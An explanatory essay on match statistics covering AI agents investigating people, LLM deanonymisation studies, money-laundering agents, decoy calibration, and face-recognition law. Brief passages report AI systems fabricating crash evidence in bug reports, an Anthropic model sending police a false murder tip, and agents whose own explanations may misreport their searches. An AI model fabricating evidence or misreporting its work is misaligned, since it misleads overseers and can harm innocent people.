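| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible, or removed by the employment check | 1,938 (46%) | 14,156 (59%) |
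| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Some families in Northern Ireland had flown abroad and come home through Dublin and across the land border, so the airline data showed them leaving but never returning. A simpler employment check, which HMRC brought back that autumn, removed 5,327 matches. Those families would probably have kept their payments throughout if the check had come first.

Moving the check cannot explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both figures include the matches that the check removed. In the rollout, HMRC looked for absences over five years instead of one, which it had not planned and noticed only later. It also began to let parents confirm their eligibility by phone, without documents, so some ineligible people may have passed. In the pilot, HMRC ended payments to anyone who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible parents who missed a letter. The National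 Audit Office warns that the two stages are hard to compare.

HMRC started again in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It now checks employment first, includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in the travel data, and gives parents at least a month to reply before suspending payments.

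## AI agents that search, investigate and report

HM Revenue & Customs relied on experienced staff to decide which records to check before it contacted a family. An AI agent can make choices like that itself. An agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, such as a search, and uses the result to pick the next one, until it has an answer to report.

Suppose a company with 20,000 employees asks an agent to find out which of them writes an anonymous blog that has published the company's secrets. The agent reads the blog for clues, such as a mention of Leeds or an interest in marathons. It then searches staff records, door-entry logs and social media for matches. It picks an employee who fits, looks for more evidence about her, and writes a report arguing that she is the blogger.

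### What the agent's report leaves out

The operator of a face search knows roughly how many photographs the program compared, but an AI agent may run 60 queries that each rank thousands of records and mention only the few queries that led to its candidate. A manager who reads the agent's report can't work out how many false hits to expect, because the report gives neither the number of comparisons nor the chance that an innocent person would match.

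The agent can also change its criteria after seeing results. The change may be as small as dropping "runs marathons" from a query that returned nobody. Suppose the report says that the employee fits three clues, each of which fits one employee in 20. If the clues are independent and the agent chose them before searching, 1 in 8,000 innocent employees would fit all three, which is two or three people in the whole company. But if the agent began with 12 such clues and reported the three that fitted her, about 390 innocent employees would also fit at least three of the 12. Pollanen's surveillance system, which accepts any 15 of 1,000 attributes, produces false alerts in the same way.

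Once the agent has a candidate, it gathers evidence about her alone. Suppose it makes 30 independent checks, each of which would turn up something suspicious for 15% of guilty employees and 10% of innocent ones. It finds three suspicious facts and reports them. Each has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1.5, so together they seem to multiply her odds of being the blogger by 3.4. But the other 27 checks found nothing, and each of those results is slightly more likely if she is innocent. Counting all 30 gives an LR of 0.72, so the checks point slightly towards her innocence.

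An early mistake can affect every later step. Suppose an agent is trying to work out which employee writes a certain blog. The blogger mentioned Leeds because of its football team, but the agent took it for the blogger's home town and searched only among employees who live there. The candidate's address, gym and commute will all fit the agent's profile of the blogger, and the report may list them as three supporting facts. All three fit because of the same misreading, so they are not independent evidence. Running the same agent again is a weak check, since it may misread the remark the same way.

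### Treating the whole investigation as one test

An overseer can ask how often the agent would build an equally strong case against an innocent person, rather than weigh each fact separately. Testers can measure this by calibrating the whole investigation, as they would a whole face search. They run the agent on old cases with known answers, once with the right person's records in the pool and once without. Suppose it makes a strong case against the right person in 60% of the first runs, and an equally strong case against somebody else in 20% of the second. A strong case then has an LR of 3. That figure covers everything the agent does, including its choice of candidate. A report with more facts would raise the LR only if such reports were right more often in the tests.

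### Linking anonymous accounts to people

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how well language models can identify the person behind an online account. In one set of tests, an agent with web access received descriptions of people from four groups and either proposed a name for each person or gave none. Three groups were forum users whose identities the researchers already knew, and whose names and other direct identifiers they had removed. The fourth was scientists who had given anonymous interviews, so the researchers had to judge those answers by hand.

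| Group | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 82% |

The forum users had all revealed who they were somewhere, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. The researchers accept that this may exaggerate how many people such a system can identify, but they expect a well-calibrated system to guess wrong no more often on other accounts. There is some reason to doubt this, because the agent's error rate varied between groups. It named the wrong person for 20% of the academics, 7% of the Hacker News users and 3% of the career group, although the academic and career groups, both from Reddit, were small.

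In a second experiment, the researchers had a system search a fixed pool of up to 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those of 987 LinkedIn users. They set the confidence threshold so that 90% of the matches the system returned were correct.

| Accounts in the pool | People matched correctly, at 90% precision |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 89,000 | 55% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45% |
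| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27% |

Precision is the same in every row because the researchers reset the threshold for each pool. As the pool grew, the system had to leave more people unmatched to keep precision at 90%. Keeping the threshold from the smallest pool would probably produce more wrong matches instead.

All 987 people had an account in the pool, so the coverage was 100%. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for lower coverage, C:

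precision = C × T / (C × T + C × W + (1 − C) × F)

When the person sought had an account in the pool of 89,000, the search returned the right account 55% of the time. It must have returned a wrong one about 6% of the time, since its precision (the share of returned matches that are correct) was 90%. Suppose it also returned an account in 6% of searches for people who had none in the pool, which is a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 6%. Precision would then fall to 48% if only one in ten of the people sought had an account in the pool, and to 8% if only one in 100 did.

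A stricter threshold can offset this. In a third experiment, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments by date to create two profiles of each user. They ran about 5,000 searches for people whose other profile was in a pool of 10,000, and about 5,000 for people whose other profile was not. They calculate that even if only one in 10,000 of the people searched for had a match in the pool, the system could find at least 9% of those matches, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct.

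That precision is very uncertain. It requires the system to return a false hit in no more than about one in a million searches for absent people, a rate too low to measure with a test of 5,000 such searches. The calculation works only if the system returned no false hits at that threshold, and even then the true rate could be as high as 3 in 5,000, which would make the precision about 1.5%.

### Agents on money-laundering cases

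Banks have begun to test language models on the money-laundering alerts that their staff now close by the million. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), fixed rules caught 78% of the suspicious alerts (their recall), but only 18% of the alerts they escalated were suspicious (their precision). A language model that saw only the alert and a little context had a recall of 60% and a precision of 31%. When the researchers also gave it relevant records, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.41 to 0.59. The paper's full method reached 0.62, so its precision or its recall was no higher than 62%.

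*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 24 cryptocurrency incidents. For each incident, the agent started with a few known transfers and traced the money through public records for up to 50 rounds of queries. In the median case, 95% of the transfers it submitted were related to the incident, according to labels from earlier studies.

In the Bitpoint case, only 0.7% of the available records were relevant, and the agent submitted 648 transfers, of which 49 were correct, a precision of 7.6%. In the ATO case, it saw 334 transfers and submitted 333, of which 51 were correct. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the account addresses in the ATO submission belonged to the labelled set. The labels may be incomplete, but an investigator who treated every address as a suspect would probably have accused many people uninvolved in the incident.

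In the three largest cases, more than 85% of what the agent submitted was correct, but it found less than 2% of the relevant transfers because it stopped after seeing only a small part of the network. If such an agent reports no link between a company and the stolen money, that is almost no evidence that the company is innocent.

### Software flaws and working demonstrations

Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, runs on billions of devices. In 2025 and early 2026 its developers received a large number of false security reports that people had produced with AI. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, debunks one in the slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The function named as the cause of a crash did not exist, and the AI had made up both the crash and the debugging session presented as proof. According to LWN, a news site about Linux,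 Stenberg tried requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, then banning them, then shaming them publicly, but the false reports kept coming. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports, as he explains in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

AI reports have since improved a great deal. In October, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) described them as usually accurate but much too wordy.

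Developers can test a claimed software flaw directly, which investigators can't do with a claim of fraud. Given a report that a certain input crashes curl, a developer can run curl with that input. If it crashes, the flaw is real no matter how many inputs the AI tried before finding that one. But somebody has to run the test, because a written account of a crash may be false, like the one in Stenberg's slides.

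In November 2026 an Anthropic service called OSS-Scanner sent curl 45 reports of security vulnerabilities, with files for reproducing the problems. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the curl developers judged that 41 of the reports (91%) identified real problems. Only five, or 11% of all the reports, identified vulnerabilities, and the other 36 identified ordinary bugs. Three of the remaining four reports described things that were not bugs. The fourth had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few of the real problems qualified.

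An earlier scan had a similar result. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes an AI report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the developers agreed that only one of them was real.

A working demonstration proves that a bug exists, but people still have to judge whether an attacker could use it. In May 2026 curl was receiving more than one security report a day, according to a passage by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. Each report takes hours to days to check, according to Stenberg's slides.

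Nobody can prove by demonstration that an employee wrote a blog or that a customer laundered money, because past events can't be rerun. Bank records may still clear a suspect by placing her elsewhere, as they did for Angela Lipps. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an Anthropic model performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives.

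### Keeping a log of the search

A log can supply much of what the agent's report leaves out. Before the search, the overseer writes down the pool, the clues, what will count as a match and when the agent should stop. During the search, software records every query, how many results it returned, each candidate the agent considered and why it rejected those it did not report. This should happen automatically, because a language model that explains its search afterwards may give a plausible account that differs from what it did.

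In the blog case, the log might show that the pool left out 3,000 contractors, which lowers coverage. It would show that the agent started with 12 clues and reported three. It might also show that the agent opened the files of eight employees and rejected two because they had no social media accounts, which is very weak evidence of innocence.

The stopping rule matters because an agent that keeps looking will eventually find something. If the agent was always going to continue until it had three suspicious facts, it would have found three about anybody, so finding three, by itself, has an LR of 1. If the log shows that it needed 30 checks, the LR is 0.72, as before. If it needed only five, the LR is about 3.

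Fu and colleagues built such a record into their tests. When the agent's history grows too long, their software compresses it for the model but keeps the full original, so a reviewer can still see what the agent looked up. They also recommend that agents record which branches they have not explored and why they left evidence out. In one case, the agent had seen 193 relevant transfers that it did not submit. All but one had an amount of zero, so the agent had probably not overlooked them. *CyberAId* (2026), a proposal for AI agents in financial companies, includes an "append-only" log of every decision, which means the system can add entries but not remove them.

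To measure how often an innocent person would have fitted the clues, the overseer has to run the agent on people known to be innocent, because even a complete log does not show this.

### Decoy runs

Biologists already do this. To identify the proteins in a sample, a laboratory cuts them into short chains called peptides, measures the masses of the peptides and their fragments, and searches a database for the peptide that best fits each measurement. As in a face search without a threshold, the best match may be wrong. *A learned score function improves the power of mass spectrometry database search* describes the standard remedy, called target-decoy competition. Researchers shuffle each real peptide to make a decoy, search the real peptides and the decoys together, and keep the best match for each measurement.

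A wrong match should be to a decoy about as often as to a real peptide. If 1,000 matches to real peptides and ten matches to decoys score above the threshold, about ten of the 1,000 are probably wrong, a false discovery rate of about 1%. *Mistle*, a paper on a protein search program, uses this ratio of decoy matches to real-peptide matches.

A bank could test an agent in the same way. Suppose the agent is about to investigate 1,000 flagged customers. The bank adds 200 decoys, customers it has already thoroughly investigated and cleared, and removes any record of the clearance from the files the agent can see. The agent investigates all 1,200 with the same tools and query limit. It makes a strong case against 90 of the flagged customers and 10 of the decoys.

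The agent has made a strong case against 5% of the decoys, the people the bank knows to be innocent. If nearly all of the 1,000 flagged customers are innocent too, it has probably made a false case against about 50 of them. Adding the ten decoys it made a case against brings the total to about 60 false cases out of 100.

Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, give this calculation as a formula. They use it for "entrapment", in which testers hide false entries in a database to check the error rate that a search program claims for itself:

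estimated share of false hits = D × (1 + 1/r) / (R + D)

Here D is the number of decoys among the hits, R is the number of real entries among them, and r is the number of decoys in the pool for each real entry. For the bank, D is 10, R is 90 and r is 0.2, which again gives 60%.

Leaving out the 1/r would give 10%, because the calculation would count the ten decoys but none of the 50 innocent customers. Wen and colleagues found this mistake in several published studies, and judged that only three of the 17 they reviewed had used entrapment correctly. They also warned that estimates for the real entries alone are usually too low in protein searches. For the bank, the estimate for real entries alone would be 50 out of 90, or 56%.

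Ten strong cases against decoys are too few for a precise estimate. The agent's true error rate could plausibly be from 2.4% to 9%, which would mean 24 to 90 false cases among the 1,000 customers. With 2,000 decoys and 100 strong cases against them, the range would narrow to about 41 to 61 false cases.

The decoys also need to be as easy to mistake for guilty people as the innocent candidates are. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, tested an agent that searches the web for bad news about a bank's customers. They ran it on people from sanctions lists and watchlists, and on clean names from academic sources, which serve as decoys. A harder test would use innocent people who share a name with a convicted fraudster, because the agent could easily attribute the fraudster's record to them.

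Decoys can help in a single investigation too, as in a blind face review. The company could give the agent 19 other employees, one at a time, as if each had been its first choice, and allow it the same number of checks on each. Someone who doesn't know which employee the agent originally picked then ranks the 20 reports. If the original pick is not the blogger and the others fit the clues as well as she does, her report has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first. If the real blogger's report would rank first 60% of the time, a first place has a likelihood ratio of at least 12.

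The company can take the 19 names from the log, which lists the other employees who fitted the clues. It does not have to know that all 19 are innocent, because if one of them is the blogger, an innocent candidate is even less likely to come first. But the agent will have investigated at least 18 innocent people, so the company should limit the agent's access to records and delete its reports afterwards.

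## Reporting a match and deciding what it justifies

The manager who receives the agent's report on the blogger has to decide whether to question the employee, discipline her or drop the matter. A detective with a face match has a similar choice. Both decisions depend partly on how the match is worded, because people draw different conclusions from the same statistics when the wording changes.

### How people read match statistics

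In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage published an experiment comparing problems stated in percentages with the same problems stated as counts. In one problem, 1% of women in a group have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Participants had to work out the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, which is 7.8%. In the count version, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. Participants reasoned correctly in 16% of the problems stated in percentages and 46% of those stated as counts.

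Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They already include the base rate, so the reader only has to divide 8 by 103.

Samuel Lindsey, Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer tried this with DNA evidence in *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (2003). They gave German law students and a smaller group of legal professionals the files of rape cases with little evidence besides a DNA match. Ten million men could have left the DNA. About 10 of them would have the same profile, and the laboratory would wrongly report a match for about 100 more. Only one of those 110 men left the DNA, so a man reported as a match has a 0.9% chance of being the source.

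| | Professionals | Law students |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out the chance correctly from probabilities | 13% | About 1% |
| Worked it out correctly from natural frequencies | 68% | 44% |
| Voted guilty after reading probabilities | 45% | 55% |
| Voted guilty after reading natural frequencies | 32% | 33% |

Natural frequencies improved the arithmetic more than the verdicts. About a third of the participants still voted to convict.

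The benefit looks smaller across the wider research. In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of 35 articles and found that people solved about 4% of such problems when given probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies. Most readers get the answer wrong even with natural frequencies, so whoever reports a match should do the division for them.

Wording can also make the same match seem stronger or weaker. Jonathan Koehler reported in 2001 that people found a DNA match more convincing when they read that the suspect would have a 0.1% chance of matching if he were not the source than when they read that one in 1,000 people in Houston would also match. The first wording makes it easy to commit the prosecutor's fallacy, while the second makes readers think of the many other people who would match, most of whom have no connection with the case.

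People don't always respond to the strength of evidence when an expert reports it as a likelihood ratio (LR). William Thompson and Eryn Newman (2015) gave 541 people a case with either a DNA match or a matching shoeprint, and varied the strength of the evidence. For DNA, stronger evidence led to more guilty verdicts whether the expert used a random match probability, an LR or a verbal scale. For shoeprints, only the random match probability had that effect. A format that works for DNA may therefore fail for a face match, which people may already trust more or less than DNA.

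Kristy Martire and colleagues (2013) found in two experiments, with 494 and 411 people, that LRs changed beliefs much less than Bayes' rule requires. When an expert described evidence as weak support for guilt, some participants became less inclined to believe the defendant was guilty. This happened mostly with verbal descriptions and less with numbers. A manager who reads that a reviewer's opinion gives "weak support" for a match might make the same mistake and count it in the candidate's favour, although even an LR of 2 doubles the odds that the match is correct.

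Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers who read a short summary. We can't assume that detectives and fraud investigators, who see matches every week, interpret them better or worse.

### A report form for one hit

A good report gives the reader the probability and shows where it came from. Suppose police have searched for a man filmed by a shop's camera. With invented numbers, the form could look like this:

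| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Image searched | Still from the shop's camera, 3 March |
| Candidate pool | 2 million people with arrest photographs |
| Coverage | About 20%; could be 10% to 40% |
| Expected false hits | 20 in every 100 searches for someone who is not in the pool |
| Runner-up | Score of 0.59, against 0.61 for the top candidate; not ruled out |
| Likelihood ratio | 3, from 2,000 test searches of this pool with similar stills |
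| Probability that the hit is right | 40%: of 300 hits like this one, about 120 are right |
| Evidence besides the face | None |
| Evidence still missing | Phone location, work records and card payments for 3 March |

The 40% comes from imagining 1,000 such searches, with the man on the film in the pool in 200 of them. In the tests, when the right person was in the pool, the program put him first with a score this high in 60% of searches, which gives 120 correct hits. It put somebody else first with a score this high in another 10%, which gives 20 wrong hits. In the 800 searches where the man is absent, 20% return a hit this strong, which gives 160 more wrong hits. That makes 300 hits, of which 120, or 40%, are right.

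The likelihood ratio of 3 is 60% divided by 20%. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. This is slightly too high because the calculation leaves out the 20 searches in which a lookalike outranks the right man.

The range for coverage matters more than that correction. The probability is 24% if coverage is 10%, and 60% if coverage is 40%. Reporting only the middle figure would hide how much the probability depends on a guess about who is in the file.

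The close runner-up is also a reason for caution. The 40% is an average over all hits with this score, including those with no close rival. Because another man scored only 0.02 lower, the chance that this hit is correct is probably below 40%. Testers with enough searches could estimate that chance by counting only hits with a rival that close.

The first line would have exposed the mistake in Fargo, where detectives thought another department had searched with the surveillance photographs. The form omits the phrase "93% match", which readers can easily mistake for the probability.

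For a fraud flag, the form gives the base rate instead of coverage, and there may be no runner-up to list. For an AI agent's report, the expected number of false hits should come from decoy runs, and the form should state how many queries and clues the agent tried.

### How probable is probable enough

Let P be the probability that the candidate is the right person. Acting against the wrong person does harm C_false, and failing to act against the right one does harm C_miss. The expected harm of acting is (1 − P) × C_false, and the expected harm of not acting is P × C_miss. Acting does less harm on average when

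(1 − P) × C_false < P × C_miss

which rearranges to

P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a wrongful arrest is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone used the same ratio when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

A quiet check of work records does far less harm than an arrest. If checking an innocent man's records is a twentieth as bad as missing the right man, the threshold for a check is 1/21, or about 5%. At 40%, the man on the form is well above that threshold but far below the one for arrest. His odds are 2 to 3, and an arrest needs odds of 10 to 1, so the police need further evidence with a combined LR of at least 15. Phone records with an LR of 100 would be enough, but a reviewer's opinion with an LR of 2 would not.

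For an arrest, P has to be the probability that the man committed the offence. If he is 95% likely to be the man on the film, and the man on the film is 90% likely to be the thief, P is about 86%, which is still too low.

C_miss and C_false depend on what happens next. C_miss is small if police can check his records and still arrest him next week, but large if he may hurt somebody tonight. C_false should include the chance that arresting the wrong man ends the search for the right one.

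The formula can also be used to work out how an officer's decision weighs the two errors. An officer who arrests on a 40% probability is acting as if a wrongful arrest were at most two-thirds as bad as a miss. Few officers would defend that ratio openly, but the law may not require a stricter one. American courts have not set a percentage for probable cause. *Suspecting with Data* (Fan, 2025) cites a federal appeals court that held that probable cause requires less evidence than is needed to establish even a basic case at trial.

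### A warning that nobody passed on

Most of the cases so far concern people harmed because somebody acted on a bad match. Failing to act on a good match can be worse. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged violent content. The company considered alerting the police but decided that the account did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, its standard for a referral. According to the Wall Street Journal, some employees had wanted to alert the police. OpenAI later changed its criteria and told the Canadian government that it would refer such an account under the new criteria.

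This was a screening problem with a very low base rate. Suppose a company bans 50,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of their owners will attack somebody. Each account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of belonging to an attacker. Suppose also that an attack is 100,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, but that a referral would prevent only one attack in ten. The expected benefit of referring an attacker is then 10,000 times the harm of a needless referral, so referring an account is justified if its chance of belonging to an attacker is above about 1 in 10,000. That is about the chance each account has, so the company could defend either referring the accounts or not referring them.

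Better sorting would show which accounts meet the threshold. If staff can pick out the 1,000 most alarming accounts, and four of the five attackers are among them, each of those accounts has a 1 in 250 chance of belonging to an attacker, which is 40 times the threshold. The other 49,000 accounts fall below the threshold. A standard that requires an imminent threat would exclude many of the 1,000, because people do not always mention a date or a plan.

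Referring all 1,000 would still send police to 996 people who were never going to attack anyone, some of them novelists or people in distress. The ratio of 100,000 is also a value judgement. Police who receive a very large number of referrals may stop reading them carefully.

A referral can be more useful than the flag alone, because police may have independent evidence to combine with it. Officers had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns from it, and a referral could have connected those facts with the chats. Nobody can know whether it would have prevented the killings, and this one miss does not show how many of OpenAI's other decisions not to refer an account were right.

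### A second reviewer in the European Union

Legislators and courts rarely set a probability. They usually require some extra step before anyone acts on a match.

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses remote biometric identification, such as a face search, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027. It does not apply to policing, border control, migration or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

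The rule guards against one careless or untrained reviewer, but much less against a lookalike good enough to convince two, as Mayfield's fingerprint convinced several examiners. Another provision, Article 26(10), bars police from making decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a retrospective search. This comes closer to requiring independent evidence, but it doesn't specify what else would be enough.

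### Other evidence before a lineup

Indiana's 2026 law limits when police can show a witness a suspect they identified through face recognition. Argueta and colleagues quote its central rule, that police "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" that the suspect committed the crime.

The lineup experiment gives a rough idea of what such a rule could achieve. Suppose police have 100 face-search leads, of which 40 are right, and put every candidate in a lineup. If witnesses choose at the same rates as the students did with the largest pool, they would pick about 22 of the 40 right men and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. Suppose instead that police first look for other evidence, find it for 30 of the right men and three of the wrong ones, and put only those candidates in lineups. Witnesses would then pick about 16 right men and, on average, fewer than one wrong one. The rule would lose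 about six correct identifications and prevent more than 11 false ones, which is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrongful arrest is worse than a miss.

The result depends on how good the other evidence is. The law, as Argueta and colleagues quote it, sets no minimum strength for that evidence, so a detective might offer his own view that the faces match. A witness who picks the suspect after the match is no better at rejecting lookalikes than before.

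Detroit accepted a similar restriction when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police may no longer arrest people based solely on face recognition or on a lineup that came from a face search, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. The settlement also required an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. An audit can find past errors that the people arrested never discovered, but it will miss searches that police did not record. The settlement applies only to Detroit.

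Fargo has temporarily banned its police from using other departments' face recognition. Investigators will also receive training in how to submit images and understand the results, according to MPR News. These changes should reduce confusion about which picture somebody searched. But a state database can also return a lookalike, and changing the database does not make detectives look for evidence such as Angela Lipps's bank records.

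### When police break their own rules

A police policy protects people only if officers follow it. Fan describes the case of Kylese Perryman, whom police in Minnesota wrongly arrested for a series of violent robberies after a face match. Hennepin County's training manual required detectives to verify such matches independently, but they had not. Perryman sued the county and lost. He had to show that the county's own policy or custom had caused the violation, and the written policy shielded the county because it forbade what the detectives did.

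Suing the officer is also difficult. American officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Breaking a department's manual does not prove that they violated one.

A face search using video from a petrol station led Detroit police to Porcha Woodruff, and the victim of a carjacking picked her photograph from a lineup. Argueta and colleagues report that the search had returned an old booking photo, but that police used an old driving licence photo in the lineup even though a newer one existed. The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive.

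In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's suit against the officer who had prepared the warrant. Levy called the arrest troubling and wrote that today's face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable" (quoted in the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). But she found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown the officer lacked probable cause. The officer had not immediately known of anything that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal.

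The decision protects an officer from liability for an error that was hard to see at the time. It also means that a face search and a lineup, which both rest on the same resemblance, can be enough to defeat a lawsuit. Officers then have little legal reason to look for evidence that might clear a suspect before they arrest her.

In November 2026, however, Judge Meredith refused at this stage to grant qualified immunity to the detective in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case, ID Tech reports. According to Osorio's complaint, the detective's department also had a policy of treating face matches only as leads. If other courts agree that the Constitution forbids an arrest on an uncorroborated match, officers can no longer say that the right is unclear. The ruling does not cover a case like Woodruff's, because the police in that case had a second piece of evidence, although it was weak.

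### What counts as corroboration

To close that gap, Fan first proposes that a face match should not provide probable cause unless it is corroborated by evidence that the match did not influence. She would apply the same rule to searches of phone locations and Google search terms.

One of her examples is Harvey Murphy, a 61-year-old man whom face recognition software linked to an armed robbery in Houston. According to his lawsuit, the shop's security staff prepared the witness, who then identified Murphy from a picture police showed them. Murphy was in California at the time. He says three inmates beat and sexually assaulted him in jail before his lawyer got him released. Under Fan's rule, police would have needed evidence besides that witness.

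*People v. Reyes*, a New York case about stolen packages, is harder. A face search returned one man, and department policy forbade an arrest on the match alone. A detective therefore compared the security footage with the man's police photograph and tattoos, and swore that he recognised the man in the footage. Fan calls this a "farcical end-run" around the policy. She is right about the face, since the detective was repeating the program's comparison. The tattoos would have been better evidence if he had written down what the thief's tattoos looked like in the footage before looking at any candidate.

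*United States v. Rickmon* is an example of sound corroboration. Sensors in Peoria, Illinois, reported two gunshots, and an officer stopped the only car he saw leaving the scene. The appeals court doubted that a sensor alert alone could justify a stop, but it upheld this stop because several people had also called 911 to report shots. The callers had heard the shots themselves, so a sensor error could not explain their reports.

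A corroboration rule still doesn't specify how much corroboration is enough. The case against the man on the form needs additional evidence with an LR of 15, but an officer could satisfy the rule with a fact that has an LR of 1.5, such as the man living in the same city. The rule will also prevent some correct arrests where the only evidence is a face match.

### What police tell the judge

In Cleveland, the dispute is about how a detective reported a match. In February 2024, street cameras filmed a man shooting another man, who later died. The gunman then ran towards 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, detectives watching that area on live cameras saw a man whose build, hairstyle, clothing and walk were similar to the gunman's go to a nearby shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a regional intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview AI and named Qeyeon Tolbert.

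A detective then asked a judge for a warrant to search Tolbert's flat. He swore that police had "received an identification" through the centre (Calabrese, 2025, *State v. Tolbert*). He did not mention face recognition or the disclaimer that the results were investigative leads. The face recognition search had returned at least eight candidate photographs, and the centre had described Tolbert only as a "likely match", according to the ACLU's 2026 brief. Officers searched the flat and found a pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit.

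The trial court excluded the evidence in January 2025. The appeals court reversed the decision that September because the trial court had not determined whether the detective had misled the judge knowingly or recklessly, or whether the rest of his statement justified the search. The dispute then returned to the appeals court, where the ACLU argued in April 2026 that the evidence should remain excluded.

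The match may well have been right. Detectives were already watching 403 East 152nd Street when the centre named Tolbert, who the detective swore was on parole at that address. Suppose one wrong candidate in 10,000 would live there. Even if the centre returned eight candidates and somebody picked Tolbert because of his address, the chance of such a coincidence is only about 8 in 10,000. If the right man was certain to live there, the address has a likelihood ratio of about 1,250, enough to turn odds of 1 to 10 into 125 to 1. Tolbert's lawyers dispute that the records showed this address. Even if he was the man in the shop, the police still had to connect him with the shooting.

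The judge who signed the warrant could not weigh any of this. The word "identification" made the face match look conclusive and hid how much depended on the address. Requiring police to disclose the search and its other candidates would prevent that error, but the judge would still need test results like those on the form to know how often such a hit is wrong.

### Telling the defence

Tolbert could challenge the warrant because prosecutors eventually disclosed the search, but many defendants never learn that one was done. Fan's second proposal would require prosecutors to tell the defence about the search in enough detail to test it, and would let the defence ask for a pretrial hearing on its reliability.

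In a New York case she describes, a man stole a packet of socks and showed a box cutter to the security guard who tried to stop him. Police got a face match, texted the photograph to the guard, their only witness, and asked, "Is this the guy?" He said yes. When the defence asked about the software, prosecutors argued that the arrest rested on the guard's identification. They then offered a plea deal that reduced the charges to a misdemeanour, and the dispute ended without disclosure.

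Details of earlier searches can matter as much as the software. In *New Jersey v. Arteaga*, an analyst in New Jersey found no match for a robbery suspect and offered to try again with better images. Investigators instead went to the New York police, whose search turned up Francisco Arteaga. A defence lawyer who knows about both searches can ask how poor the images were and how many attempts it took to get a name.

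Disclosure comes after the arrest, so it helps prevent wrongful convictions but not wrongful arrests. It also does little for someone who accepts a plea deal before seeing the records.

Fan's third proposal is to let expert witnesses explain to juries how such searches go wrong. That could help jurors who think a computer match is infallible. But Thompson and Newman's participants often misread the statistics even after hearing an expert testify. An expert should therefore give the jury the final count, such as 120 correct hits out of 300, instead of asking jurors to calculate it.
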